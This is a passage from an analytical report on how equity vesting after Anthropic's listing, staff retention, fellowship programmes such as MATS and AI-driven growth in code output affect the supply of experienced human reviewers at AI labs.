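If options vest in four equal yearly instalments, a 2024 hire with $66 million in options would have earned half of them after two years. Leaving then would cost her $33 million, more than almost any rival would offer, but she would keep the other $33 million. Someone who joined in 2021 on the same schedule would have earned all of their first grant by 2025, so they would have only options from later grants to lose by leaving.

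For new hires the shares are a more ordinary incentive. They opened at $111.50 and closed their second day at $88.30, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026), so a recent grant could have lost a fifth of its value in two days. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that they were back up to $99 by 30 November.

### Restrictions on selling

After most listings, employees must wait three to six months to sell any shares. Anthropic let everyone except its founders sell up to 10% of their shares on the first day, and will allow another 35% after it publishes its annual results in early 2027. Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* puts the first day's maximum at 316 million shares, worth about $26 billion at the offer price. If that was 10%, everyone except the founders held about $262 billion in total, close to Fore's figure of $232 billion for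 current employees alone.

The founders must keep most of their shares for up to a year. They may transfer up to 29% of them after the results for the first quarter of 2027, or 180 days after the prospectus, whichever comes first. Other releases continue through 2027, though many of those shares belong to investors. The schedule sets the maximum that holders may sell, so actual sales could be lower.

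After the first two opportunities to sell shares, most employees will have to use a trading plan, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. They choose the number of shares, price and date in advance, then wait at least 30 days, and often 60, before selling. Other large technology companies usually require only senior managers to use such plans.

These rules delay sales but give people little direct reason to stay, because someone who resigns keeps her vested shares. The plans may still help oversight. Teresa Greenip, a wealth adviser to Anthropic employees, said they could make it easier for executives to discuss sensitive information with staff. An engineer who finds a dangerous flaw in an unreleased model cannot quickly sell her shares before the news becomes public, so Anthropic has less reason to keep the finding from colleagues who could check it.

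### The prospect of an exodus

On the day of the listing, Palazzolo's *Will Anthropic's IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* raised the possibility that many would leave. The employees with the most money also have other reasons to leave. Nolan writes that most early employees came from the AI safety community, and that some prominent members of that community broke with Anthropic before the listing. Weinberg writes that many early employees have become increasingly alarmed about what advanced AI could do.

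Hill's chief executive, Andrew Benson, told CNN that Anthropic's turnover had been very low because its success had been obvious for some time and employees knew what leaving would cost them, according to 24 Chasa's *5100 служители на Anthropic станаха милионери след борсовия дебют на компанията* (2026). His explanation fits the years when the share price was rising and few employees could sell. It would still apply to recent hires, who have yet to earn most of their grants, but much less to those who joined in 2021 or 2022.

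Rivals will try to recruit Anthropic's staff. In its prospectus, Anthropic describes competition for qualified employees as exceptionally intense and says it has escalated significantly, according to The Free Press Journal. The salaries at AI labs and the frequent moves between them support this claim.

No prominent departure from Anthropic appears to have become public in the eleven days between the listing and the end of November. That is too soon to tell whether the listing will lead staff to leave, since employees could sell only a tenth of their holdings and some may be waiting for another instalment to vest. The months after the annual results will be a better test.

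Company-wide figures could easily hide a damaging loss of experienced staff. By the earlier estimate, about 790 of the people at Anthropic at the end of 2024 were still there in September 2026. At the same exit rate of 0.10 a year, about 75 of them would leave over the following year. If their new wealth tripled the rate, about 205 would leave. The additional 130 departures would be only 2.5% of the company's staff. But if the fast-growing firm in the capacity model lost 130 veterans at once and replaced them with newcomers, its oversight capacity would fall by 18%.

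### Retention rates by company

The earlier estimates of exits use two-year retention rates from SignalFire's 2025 talent report. TechRepublic also gives the report's rate for Meta. The last column of the table converts each rate into an average yearly loss.

| Company | Still there after two years | Average loss per year |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 12% |
| OpenAI | 67% | 18% |
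| Meta | 64% | 20% |

SignalFire, an investor, estimated these rates from public profiles, which people may update late or not at all. The small difference between Anthropic and Google DeepMind means very little, because Anthropic had only 85 employees at the start of 2023, near the end of the hiring period that SignalFire covered. If the group contained about 100 people, two more departures would have removed the gap. OpenAI's rate is further behind, so its gap is less likely to be due to chance.

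A young company also has few groups of employees who were hired long enough ago to measure long-term retention. SignalFire, as quoted in *#2 AI Labs*, counted who was still employed at the end of their second year, so its rate doesn't cover the fourth or fifth year, when a typical first grant has vested. The report came out in May 2025, long before Anthropic's employees could sell shares on the stock market.

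SignalFire also found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to go the other way, and nearly eleven times more likely to leave Google DeepMind for Anthropic. It attributed the DeepMind result partly to the lab's larger and longer-serving team, which gave rivals more people to recruit.

### Large offers, bonuses and non-competes

In 2025, Meta offered some AI researchers packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Dario Amodei refused to match them at Anthropic. He argued that an employee should not earn ten times as much as an equally skilled colleague just because Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, happened to pick them. TechRepublic reports that at least two engineers left Anthropic for Meta. Amodei said others would not even talk to Zuckerberg.

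Exame reports that several of Meta's expensive recruits left soon after joining. Some researchers also think they have only a few years to earn such high pay, because AI systems may soon do part of their work. This gives them a reason to accept the best offer now, even if they like their current employer.

A company that makes one huge offer may also upset the colleagues who did not receive one. Amodei's approach avoids some of this resentment, but people doing similar work at Anthropic still differ vastly in wealth because they joined at different times.

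In October 2025, OpenAI completed a $6.6 billion share sale that valued the company at about $500 billion, according to tportal's *AI div spreman za izlazak na burzu*. Such sales let employees get cash for their shares without leaving or waiting for the company to go public. But, like a public listing, they also make it easier for employees who have become rich to leave.

According to press reports in August 2025, OpenAI would also pay special bonuses to about 1,000 of its researchers and engineers over two years. Like vesting equity, a bonus paid over time gives people a reason to stay, but its value does not depend on the share price.

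That December, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had stopped making new hires wait six months before any shares vested. New hires who leave in the first few months therefore forfeit less. The change could help oversight, because a newcomer who discovers a serious problem in her fourth month can object without risking her entire grant.

Business Insider reported in April 2025 that some Google DeepMind staff in Britain had non-compete terms, which barred them from joining a rival for up to a year after leaving while Google continued to pay them. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, does not enforce such terms against ordinary employees.

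A non-compete can discourage rivals from making an offer, since few labs want to wait a year for a researcher. It may also give DeepMind's plans time to go out of date before someone takes them elsewhere. But when a researcher resigns, DeepMind loses her help immediately, and no other lab can have her check its models until the non-compete ends. If she stays only because of the contract, she may do her work but take little interest in teaching newcomers.

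### Mission and influence

Anthropic tries to hire people who would stay for reasons other than money. It asks job candidates how they would feel if it gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its shares became worthless, according to *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026). Amodei reportedly worries that the company's huge financial rewards could make it harder to retain people who are committed to its mission.

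The question is a good one, but candidates can prepare for it. Some have paid coaches more than $4,000 to help them through the company's hiring process. One candidate wrote on the anonymous site Blind that they had admitted they would not be happy, but an applicant attracted mainly by the shares has good reason to rehearse a better answer. What people have already given up is probably stronger evidence of commitment, and the employees who turned down Meta showed strong commitment by that measure.

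Anthropic also matches donations. Employees hired before 17 May 2024 can pledge up to half of their vested shares to charity, and the company will add three shares for each one pledged. Later hires can pledge up to a quarter, which the company matches one for one. If an early employee pledged $5 million in shares, charities would receive $20 million in total. The match makes having worked at Anthropic more attractive to people who mainly want to do good, but it doesn't necessarily give them a reason to stay.

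Researchers also want computing power, influence over what a lab builds and freedom to follow their own technical approach, according to Exame. Offering these may be especially effective at keeping researchers who have enough money, because they cannot buy access to an unreleased frontier model or the authority to stop its launch.

Anthropic is also giving its employees some formal influence. Its registration statement describes a class of shares for employees other than the founders, which has no financial value and carries votes only on limited matters. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that founders and employees together can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects most of the company's directors. If so, which employees stay could affect how Anthropic governs itself as well as how it checks its models.

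### Contracts that silence people

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement that barred them from criticising the company, potentially for life. Those who refused risked losing their vested shares. After Kelsey Piper revealed the terms in Vox, Sam Altman said he was embarrassed by them and that OpenAI had never taken anyone's vested shares. The company dropped the threat and released most former employees from the ban on criticism.

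Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance, was one of those who had refused to sign. He said the shares he expected to lose made up about 85% of his family's wealth. Companies that use such terms presumably know that few people would give up so much to be able to speak.

Labs need ordinary confidentiality rules to protect model designs and security plans. A ban on criticizing the lab goes further, because it can stop a former employee from saying that a safety review was rushed even if she reveals no technical secrets. Veterans who have left are among the few people outside a lab who can tell whether its public account of its testing is plausible. Silencing them makes it easier for the lab to ignore objections from current staff.

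Threatening vested shares also affects veterans most, since they usually have the most to lose. Someone who plans to leave in a year may avoid a public dispute now if she expects to need the company's goodwill to keep or sell her shares.

Ordinary vesting can also discourage objections, although less severely. In the worked example, $300,000 of the engineer's pay vests on a single day each year. If she has to decide a month before that day whether to delay an important launch, she has a strong reason not to antagonize someone who could dismiss her. Monthly instalments of $25,000 would pay her the same over the year but put much less at stake on any one date.

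Shares also give reviewers a financial interest in the result. If Anthropic's share price fell 10%, an employee with $10 million in shares would lose $1 million, more than most people there earn in annual salary. But holding shares need not make people oppose caution. On 30 November, Amodei announced that, to strengthen its safeguards, Anthropic would postpone training its next generation of models from November to January, and the price rose 8%. One day's rise does not establish that investors welcomed the delay.

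### Whom the money keeps

Share grants give staff a reason to stay whether or not a lab needs them for oversight. A recruiter may have as large a grant as the only engineer who understands the test software, and whichever of them joined first will usually gain more. Money is probably most effective for keeping newcomers, who have yet to earn most of their shares. It has less effect on the early employees who know most about a lab's past failures, because they have already earned so much.

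Wealth can make the veterans who remain better overseers. Someone with $30 million can refuse to approve a release without worrying about her mortgage if she loses her job. She can also afford to resign, so the lab has to give her reasons besides money to stay. If she has lost confidence in its commitment to safety, another equity grant probably won't change her mind, but evidence that managers act on her objections might.

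A lab could identify veterans whose departure would leave a system with no experienced reviewer, and offer them new grants before their original ones run out. The payments should depend on staying and training a successor rather than on launching a model by a certain date, because a launch bonus would reward reviewers for approving the model. Managers might misjudge who is hard to replace, and colleagues who received nothing could feel slighted. Still, a few dozen such grants would cost far less than raising everybody's pay.

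Some staff who no longer need the salary may value a change of role more than further pay. Exame reports that when Lilian Weng left Thinking Machines, the AI company she co-founded, she said that her role was affecting her health and that she wanted more focused work. A researcher might stay if offered a year with fewer trainees and more time for her own work.

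## Hiring experienced people and training new ones

A lab short of experienced staff can hire experienced people from elsewhere or train people with little experience. Hiring is quicker, but some of what a new hire knows may be useless at the lab. Training adds to the total number of people who can do the work, but it takes years and uses experienced staff's time.

### Dario Amodei's case for talent density

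In a 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Dario Amodei*), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why the company hires selectively. He compared a company of 100 people, all very able and committed to its mission, with a company of 1,000 in which 200 people fit that description and the other 800 are random employees of big technology firms. Although the larger company has twice as many excellent people, Amodei thinks the smaller one works better because its people trust and inspire one another, while the larger one is slowed down by additional rules and internal disputes. This concentration of ability is usually called talent density.

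Amodei gave rough figures for how Anthropic had applied the idea. The company grew from 300 people to about 800 in the first seven or eight months of 2024, then deliberately slowed, reaching 900 or 950 three months later. The growth rate, g, therefore fell from about 1.6 to between 0.5 and 0.7. Even at the slower rate, headcount would double in 12 to 18 months. He thought a company reached an inflection point at around a thousand people and should grow much more carefully from there. Anthropic now has more than 5,000 people.

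In the capacity model, sustained growth at the earlier rate would take up about all the veterans' time. With g at 0.7 and an exit rate of 0.10, oversight capacity per employee would be 0.31, nearly twice the fast-growing firm's 0.17. Slowing down would have helped oversight even if the quality of new staff had not improved.

The comparison is less convincing, because no lab hires at random. Labs usually have to choose between hiring someone slightly below their usual standard and leaving a job undone. Trusting colleagues is also a poor substitute for checking their work. The newcomer who misread the hacking tests was capable and conscientious, and colleagues who trusted her would have accepted her report.

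Talent density depends mostly on general skill and motivation. Amodei said that experience is often a disadvantage in research because people newer to a field look at it with fresh eyes. That may be true of inventing a training method, but a newcomer would not have recognised a fault from two models earlier.

### How well experience travels

Amodei also said that Anthropic had hired many senior people, including some from rival AI companies. A lab gains experience this way only to the extent that what these people learned elsewhere still applies at the new lab.

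*Can They Take It With Them?* (Groysberg, Lee and Nanda, 2008), the study of star financial analysts mentioned earlier, found that the decline in performance after changing firms depended on the kind of move. Analysts who joined a less capable firm, or moved without colleagues, declined most. Those who moved between equally capable firms did worse for two years. Analysts who joined a more capable firm, or brought teammates with them, showed no significant decline.

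Part of the drop could be due to earlier good luck. Analysts become stars after unusually good years, and their next few years would probably be more ordinary at any firm. But that would also affect analysts who joined better firms, and they did not decline. Better firms may have been better at choosing analysts whose success would last, so the comparison does not rule out luck. The data are also old, as Groysberg and Nanda's working paper covers analysts at investment banks from 1988 to 1996.

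In *The Firm Specificity of Individual Performance* (2006), Robert Huckman and Gary Pisano looked for the same effect among heart surgeons, some of whom operate at several hospitals during the same period. Comparing one surgeon's results across hospitals avoids a weakness of studying job changes, which is that people who change employers may differ from those who stay. If even a surgeon's skill depends partly on the hospital, a lab should not expect a new reviewer to be as good in her first month as she was in her old job.

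In some occupations, people do take nearly all their expertise with them when they change employers. MIT Sloan Management Review's *When ‘Stars’ Migrate, Do They Still Perform Like Stars?* gives hair stylists, massage therapists and restaurant chefs as examples. Someone who designs training methods may be more like the chef than the analyst, since much of her knowledge is about how neural networks behave at any lab. Someone who decides whether a strange test result should delay a release depends far more on knowledge specific to her own lab.

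MATS, a non-profit that trains AI safety researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. Its *Any recommendation to the juniors on where/how to gain career capital* reports that AI labs separate safety research from building safety measures into their products. For the product work, labs rely heavily on engineers they already employ, who know the company's systems and standards. According to the report, nobody can study this work outside a frontier lab.

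The analysts who moved between equally capable firms performed worse for two years, and moves between leading labs are probably similar. At Anthropic's estimated growth and exit rates, only about 11% of its staff have been there for at least two years. Senior engineers may well adjust faster than analysts did, particularly if the labs use similar software, but there appear to be no data on how they perform after changing labs.

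### One lab's hire is another lab's loss

Recruiting from a rival moves experience between labs without adding to the total. *OpenAI is betting millions on building AI talent from the ground up* (Lazarus, 2025) cites estimates that only about 2,000 people worldwide can advance research on large language models, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude. Higher pay may eventually attract more people to the field, but it cannot increase the number who have five years' experience this year.

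Moves between labs can temporarily reduce their combined oversight capacity. Suppose two labs, each the size of the fast-growing firm in the capacity model, each recruit 100 veterans from the other. Headcount stays the same, but the recruits are new to their labs, so each lab's oversight capacity falls by about 14%, as in the earlier example of 100 resignations. The loss would last a year if the recruits took a year to ramp up, or six months if their background let them learn twice as fast.

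The model also leaves out some gains. A recruit may know of a test that her old lab used and her new one lacks, or she may do more good in a job where managers listen to her. And hiring from outside AI does enlarge the field, as when Anthropic recruits physicists or a bank's security engineer joins OpenAI. These recruits bring general skills but have even more to learn about AI models than someone from a rival lab.

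The analyst research led Groysberg to recommend spending less on outside stars. In *Transferable skills?* (Groysberg, 2011), he argues that companies should focus on developing the best people they already employ. At a lab where most employees are recent hires, that means training people whom nobody yet considers stars.

### From application to research project

MATS runs one of the largest training programmes for AI safety researchers. Its fellows spend 10 to 12 weeks on a research project with an experienced mentor, who often works at a lab. For the summer of 2026 it planned for 120 fellows and 100 mentors, according to MATS's *Summer 2026*, and it has since moved to three cohorts a year.

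Applicants to MATS describe their background, name two referees and take a 20-minute reasoning test. Those interested in experimental research may then have to complete a three-to-five-hour coding assessment and a test of research taste, the ability to recognise a promising question. Mentors interview and rank the remaining candidates, candidates rank the projects they would like to join, and MATS makes offers based on both rankings.

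About 2,200 people applied to MATS for the summer of 2026. MATS used a language model to remove those who clearly fell short and score the rest, then passed about 600 to the mentors and made about 120 offers, an acceptance rate of 5.5% (MATS, 2026). The rate was 33% in the summer of 2022, when the programme first took open applications, according to a comment from MATS in *The bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*.

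One large group of mentors opens the programme with a session where dozens of researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI and other organisations propose projects. Fellows try some of the projects for about a week, state their preferences, and start work with a mentor in the second week. Fellows and mentors meet for at least an hour a week and exchange messages in between. Most fellows also see a research manager, who helps them plan and deals with practical obstacles. Fellows submit a research plan halfway through the programme and present their results at the end.

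Fellows who want to continue can apply for another 6 to 12 months of funding, and MATS has recently accepted roughly 80% of those who applied. Others look for jobs, often with help from their mentor. According to the 2025 interviews, employers trust a recommendation from someone who has worked directly with a candidate more than credentials, interviews or even publications. Fellowships are therefore useful partly because they give mentors a long time to assess fellows' work.

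MATS says that 75% of people who completed its programme before 2026 now work on making AI safe, transparent or secure. We can't tell from this figure how many joined labs, because it covers the whole field. We also can't tell how many would have found such work without the programme, because MATS accepts one applicant in eighteen and so starts with unusually capable people.

A 2025 survey of MATS alumni gives a little evidence that fellows learn something. When asked how the programme had helped them, 32 respondents mentioned better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. But people who had done well were probably more likely to reply, and MATS treats the survey as an upper bound on the programme's effect.

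### Training inside a lab

The Anthropic Fellows Program follows a similar pattern but leads more directly to a job. Anthropic began with a pilot for 10 to 15 fellows, and more than 200 people have taken part since early 2025. They work for four months on projects that Anthropic researchers propose, usually aiming to publish a paper. Each fellow has a computing budget of about $15,000 a month, and Built In reports a stipend of $3,850 a week.

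According to Anthropic, over 65% of fellows have published work from the programme, and over 35% of those in past cohorts went on to work full-time on AI safety at the company. An earlier job advertisement said that over 40% had received a full-time offer. The last two figures may differ because they cover different cohorts or because some people turned their offers down.

The OpenAI Residency is a six-month salaried position for people from fields such as physics and neuroscience who have not specialised in AI. Its launch announcement said that residents would work with OpenAI's teams on active projects, whereas the company's earlier training programmes had centred more on a curriculum. Lazarus reports that OpenAI took about 30 residents a year, paid them at an annual rate of $210,000, and offered a permanent job to nearly everyone who performed well. Everyone who had received an offer by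 July 2025 accepted it. OpenAI's 2026 advertisement says only that the company may consider some residents for permanent roles.

| Programme | Length | Intake | Mentors | What happens afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 10–12 weeks, with a possible extension of 6–12 months | 120 in summer 2026 | 100 | 75% of pre-2026 alumni work in the field |
| Anthropic Fellows Program | 4 months | Over 200 since early 2025 | No figure | Over 35% of past fellows joined Anthropic |
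| OpenAI Residency | 6 months | About 30 a year, as of 2025 | No figure | Nearly all who did well received offers, as of 2025 |

These programmes supply only a small part of the labs' growth. If 35% of 200 fellows joined Anthropic, they would add 70 people to a company of 5,300. A year's intake of OpenAI residents is less than 1% of the 3,500 people the company planned to add between March and December 2026. The programmes could still matter a great deal to particular research groups. Seventy people with a proven interest in safety would be a large addition to almost any safety team, although the fellowship now also has tracks in subjects such as computing performance and economics.

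A fellow who joins the lab where she trained has a head start on other newcomers because she already knows some colleagues and tools. But if getting up to speed takes a year, she is still a newcomer. If her fellowship project was intended for publication, it may have taught her little about the private test software and release decisions she would need to know as a reviewer.

### The mentor limit

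A programme can add desks and computing power within months, but its mentors must already have experience. Suppose 50 mentors each train fellows three at a time, for six months each. They would train 300 people a year. If a fifth of those people could lead research and review other people's after three more years of work, each year's fellows would eventually include 60 who could do both.

The first 30 senior reviewers will emerge three and a half years after the programme starts, by which time 1,050 people will have completed it. Until then, only the original 50 mentors can supervise anyone. After that, the programme produces 60 potential mentors a year, so the number of mentors could more than double in twelve months. On these assumptions, a programme that started in January 2027 would produce no senior reviewers before the middle of 2030, however many fellows it took.

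How much time each fellow needs is less clear. Three fellows who each get an hour a week take up less than a tenth of a mentor's working time. But one research group in MATS says that two or three hours each is not unusual, and at three hours, meetings alone fill nearly a quarter of a 40-hour week. Reading code and drafts takes more time, but the load is still well below that in the capacity model, where three newcomers would take up three-quarters of a veteran's time. Fellows need less help partly because most of them never work on the systems a lab depends on, which is also why they learn less about those systems.

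MATS has avoided giving each mentor more fellows as it has grown. It had 31 fellows and 7 mentors in the summer of 2022, or more than four fellows per mentor. Three years later it had 98 fellows and 57 mentors, and by 2026 the ratio had fallen to 1.2 fellows per mentor. Individual mentors differ widely, though. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who studies the inner workings of models, has worked with about 60 fellows over the years. Someone who enjoys teaching and does it well can train far more people than three at a time would suggest.

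### Too few research leads

Most evidence from employers indicates that senior people are harder to find than junior ones. In the 2025 interviews, organisations told MATS that they lacked researchers who could supervise others. Some had the money to hire juniors but not the people to guide them, so they looked for recruits who needed almost no supervision. BlueDot's *We asked AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*, based on conversations with more than ten hiring managers, similarly found that they most wanted people who could lead work independently.

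Job advertisements are consistent with this. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) counted 69 vacancies at eight safety organisations on 17 June. Only about four (6%) were open to people at the start of their careers, while 46% had an explicitly senior title. This is one person's count from a single day, and it excludes the frontier labs and the many jobs that organisations fill without advertising.

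*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of published material on hiring in the field, projects that 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete technical research fellowships in 2026. That total may count some people twice, because people sometimes complete more than one programme. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* found 13 who had moved directly between MATS and SPAR, another training programme. Even so, there are many more graduates than advertised junior jobs at the eight organisations in the snapshot, though labs, universities and governments will employ some of the others.

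The careers organisation 80,000 Hours asked 38 people who run organisations in the field which profiles were hardest to find. Its *Survey results* (2025) lists chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers and European citizens who know about AI, but not research leads. Several respondents also thought one to three years' relevant experience plus a short course could be enough for many jobs, though not for technical AI research, where the other sources report the shortage.

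The largest labs may also want different skills from smaller organisations. In 2024, yams, Jones and colleagues asked employers, on behalf of MATS, about their hiring needs. Safety teams at the largest labs preferred people who could run experiments quickly over people who could manage and support research, while organisations with 10 to 30 staff had the opposite preference. The large labs may already have had more managers, and two years of rapid growth since then could have changed that.

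None of these sources measures the shortage directly. The 2025 interviews give impressions but no counts. MATS and BlueDot both run training programmes, so they have an interest in how the field sees its hiring problems. Their findings don't especially favour such programmes, though, since an organisation that wants only experienced people has less use for recent graduates.

MATS turns mentors away, which counts against the idea of a mentor shortage. For the winter of 2024–25, 87 people applied to be mentors. Together they wanted 223 fellows, but the programme planned to take only 80. Another 115 people applied to be mentors the following summer. By the winter of 2026, MATS was accepting only 27% of mentor applicants.

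A researcher who is willing to mentor may not be able to supervise a member of staff. MATS pays the fellow, selects from a very large pool, provides a research manager and ends the arrangement after three months. An employer has none of those advantages. Outside advisers also rate the applicants, and MATS wants only those it expects to be good. When it tried to fill its last places in 2024, some mentors took fewer fellows than it had offered them, and it ended up with 77 fellows. There may be too few researchers who can train an assistant to do independent research, even if plenty would like a capable one for a summer.

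### Whether to take more trainees now

The best reason to expand training programmes soon is that trainees take time to become senior. A lab that will need reviewers in 2030 cannot wait until 2029 to start training them. Applications from would-be mentors suggest that some mentoring capacity is unused, and the programmes reject many people who might have done well. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* points out that even the best selection methods correlate only moderately with later job performance, so when a programme accepts 3% of applicants, luck decides many of the borderline cases.

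However, every extra fellow takes time from someone who could be doing research or checking a model. A company that lends its best reviewers to a fellowship during a major release may make mistakes that they would have caught. MATS's interviewees said that the quality of supervision falls once a senior researcher has too many juniors, and that three months is often too short to tell independent researchers from those who do well only under close guidance. More graduates also mean more work for employers, who already sort through growing numbers of applications, some of them written with AI. If AI takes over much of the work that juniors now do, many trainees may also find fewer jobs.

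The disagreement is largely about how fast quality falls as each mentor takes on more people. In the earlier example, raising the number of fellows per mentor from three to five would increase the yearly total from 300 to 500. If a fifth still became senior reviewers, the programme would eventually produce 100 a year instead of 60. But if thinner supervision cut that share below 12%, the programme would produce fewer than 60 while using more of the mentors' time. Nobody seems to have measured how the share changes as mentors take on more fellows.

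Adding mentors is safer than giving each mentor more fellows, and both the surplus of applicants at MATS and hiring more research managers make it possible. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* describes research managers as particularly hard to find, but notes that a good one need not be an outstanding researcher, which widens the pool of candidates. They can handle planning, practical problems and feedback on writing, while the mentor judges the research.

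Labs could also relieve mentors by scheduling cohorts around major releases, and by having someone who finished the programme a year or two earlier supervise a fellow's second project. The junior mentor would learn to supervise while a veteran was still available to correct her. To learn whether any of this works, programmes would have to follow their graduates for longer. The share who are supervising other people three or four years later would be a much better indicator of the supply of reviewers than the share who find jobs in the field, which is easy to report.

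## AI agents and the supply of human reviewers

A lab that stops hiring and keeps all its veterans could still run short of reviewers, because AI agents now let each employee produce far more work. Experience dilution lowers the share of staff who can check work unsupervised, but agents can increase the amount each veteran has to check even if that share stays the same.

### Output per engineer at Anthropic

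In September 2026, Claude models wrote 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's shared code, according to Mint's summary of the company's prospectus. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) puts the share at a little over 80% in May and in the low single digits before February 2025.

The 45-fold rise in code per engineer mentioned earlier also comes from the prospectus. In June, Anthropic had put the increase at eightfold for the second quarter. Taken literally, the two figures mean that output per engineer rose more than fivefold in one quarter. Part of the gap may arise because the June figure describes the typical engineer and the later one describes the average, which a few people who each run dozens of agents can raise a great deal.

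Anthropic calls even the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. In March, 130 of its research staff estimated how much more they produced with its Mythos Preview model than they would without any AI. The median estimate was about four times as much, and Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. For reviewers, though, the amount of code matters as well as its value, because they have to read a change to find out whether it is useful.

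Suppose an engineer wrote 100 lines a day in 2024 and a colleague could read them carefully in 20 minutes. At 45 times the output, the colleague would need 15 hours to read each day's code. Reviewers can't read that much, so they must be reading some of the code faster, leaving some to software, or skipping some. Anthropic warned in June that human review would become the bottleneck if people could not keep up with Claude. According to the technology news site The Decoder, that had already happened at the company.

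The average number of agents per employee also doesn't show who checks the agents' output, or whether anyone reads it. If a lab with 5,300 employees had 30,000 agents running at once, it would average about six per employee, but its recruiters might run none and a single engineer a hundred. In the fast-growing firm from the capacity model, 30,000 agents would mean about 17 per veteran, or 33 per full-time-equivalent veteran after subtracting the time spent mentoring.

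### Review at a company that doubled its output

The most detailed evidence of how review changes comes from a medium-sized business software company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged into the company's code each month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers there, from January 2024 to April 2026.

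The company did not reach the target until the tenth month. By then the average active developer was submitting 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025. The median change had also grown from 35 lines to 61, so developers were not simply splitting their work into smaller pieces. AI probably explains only part of the increase. After allowing for changes that affected everyone in a given month, He and colleagues attribute a roughly 1.5-fold increase to AI. That estimate is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI.

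| Measure | Before the AI drive | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| All pull requests, relative to early 2025 | 1 | 3.1 |
| Number of reviewers, relative to early 2025 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Pull requests per reviewer, relative to early 2025 | 1 | 2.0 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
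| Share with an automated review | 19% | 84% |
| Share merged | 91% | 85% |

The total rose faster than output per developer because the number of active developers also grew, by a factor of about 1.5. The number of reviewers grew by the same factor, so hiring did not change the load on each reviewer. That load doubled because each developer produced more.

Since the total number of pull requests more than tripled, roughly nine times as many went without human review at the end as at the start. People commented on about two-thirds more pull requests than before, but these made up a smaller share of the total. The median reviewer still commented on about three a month and approved about twice as many without comment. The author learns nothing from a silent approval, even if the reviewer read the work carefully.

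The company did not get faster at careful review. Before output rose sharply, the slowest tenth of pull requests that received a human comment took at least 63 hours from first edit to merge. That figure peaked at about 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. The company kept up by putting a smaller share of its changes through this kind of review.

Coarse measures of quality barely changed. The share of pull requests that reverted (undid) an earlier change fell slightly. After merging a change written with AI, developers were more likely to submit a bug fix within a week, but the likelihood of submitting a new feature rose by almost as much, apparently because they were busier. He and colleagues conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, but they cannot rule out slower damage. Reverts and quick fixes only reflect problems that somebody notices. If the newcomer who misread the hacking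 tests had submitted her report as a pull request, it would have counted as merged and never reverted.

The company gave its developers unlimited access to AI tools, as a lab might, and had many new projects. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in codebases started since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, and the smaller increase could be due to chance. The older code also used different technology, which might partly explain the gap. Still, the result is consistent with work on long-lived systems depending on knowledge that the tools lacked.

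Evidence from public code is closer to AI labs but less complete. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations, including 179 prominent AI developers. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI, and typically about eight percentage points fewer of those that did. Weighting the results by contributor removed the gap. Among people who ran fleets of agents, the review rate fell below 30%. Their rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before such agents were in use, so part of the difference comes from how these people already worked.

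He and colleagues likewise found that, for the same author in the same month, changes written with AI were no less likely to receive human review. Reviewers therefore seem more likely to skip a change because they have too many to read than because AI wrote it.

*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that, in the open-source projects it examined, 67.5% of the pull requests people made with AI came from contributors who did not count as owners of the code. Most of these AI-assisted pull requests closed without an explicit review, and those from people with little ownership went through faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members. If the same happened at a lab, newcomers would get the least help judging an agent's work, even though they are the least able to judge it themselves.

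### Learning with an AI assistant

A lab that needs more reviewers also has to consider how AI affects the way people learn to review. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested this with 52 programmers, more than half of whom had at least seven years' experience. Each had to complete two short tasks using Trio, a code library that was new to them and that helps a program do several things at once.

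Half of the programmers, chosen at random, could use a chat assistant that saw their code and could write complete solutions. Everyone had up to 35 minutes and was told to finish as fast as they could. They then took a 14-question quiz, without AI, on three skills a reviewer needs: understanding Trio's concepts, reading code and finding faults in it.

The group with AI scored 17% lower, a difference that would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.010). The group was also not significantly faster on average, partly because some people spent more than 30% of the available time writing questions to the assistant. Shen and Tamkin think the other group learned more because its members ran into errors and had to solve them on their own.

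Some people learned well with AI. Shen and Tamkin found six patterns of use in the screen recordings. In three of them, people kept thinking for themselves, for example by asking for explanations, and average scores ranged from 65% to 86%. The other three averaged between 24% and 39%. People who handed over all the coding finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes, but scored 39%. The best scores came from people who let the assistant write the code and then made sure they understood it.

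These comparisons are much weaker evidence than the main result. Only about 26 people had the assistant, so each pattern describes a handful of them. They also chose how to use it, so those who asked for explanations may have been better learners anyway. The trial used GPT-4o, an old model by 2026, and tested people straight after one short session. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) looked for similar effects outside an experiment. It found that successive groups of learners practised differently, in a way consistent with AI use, but could not establish that AI was the cause.

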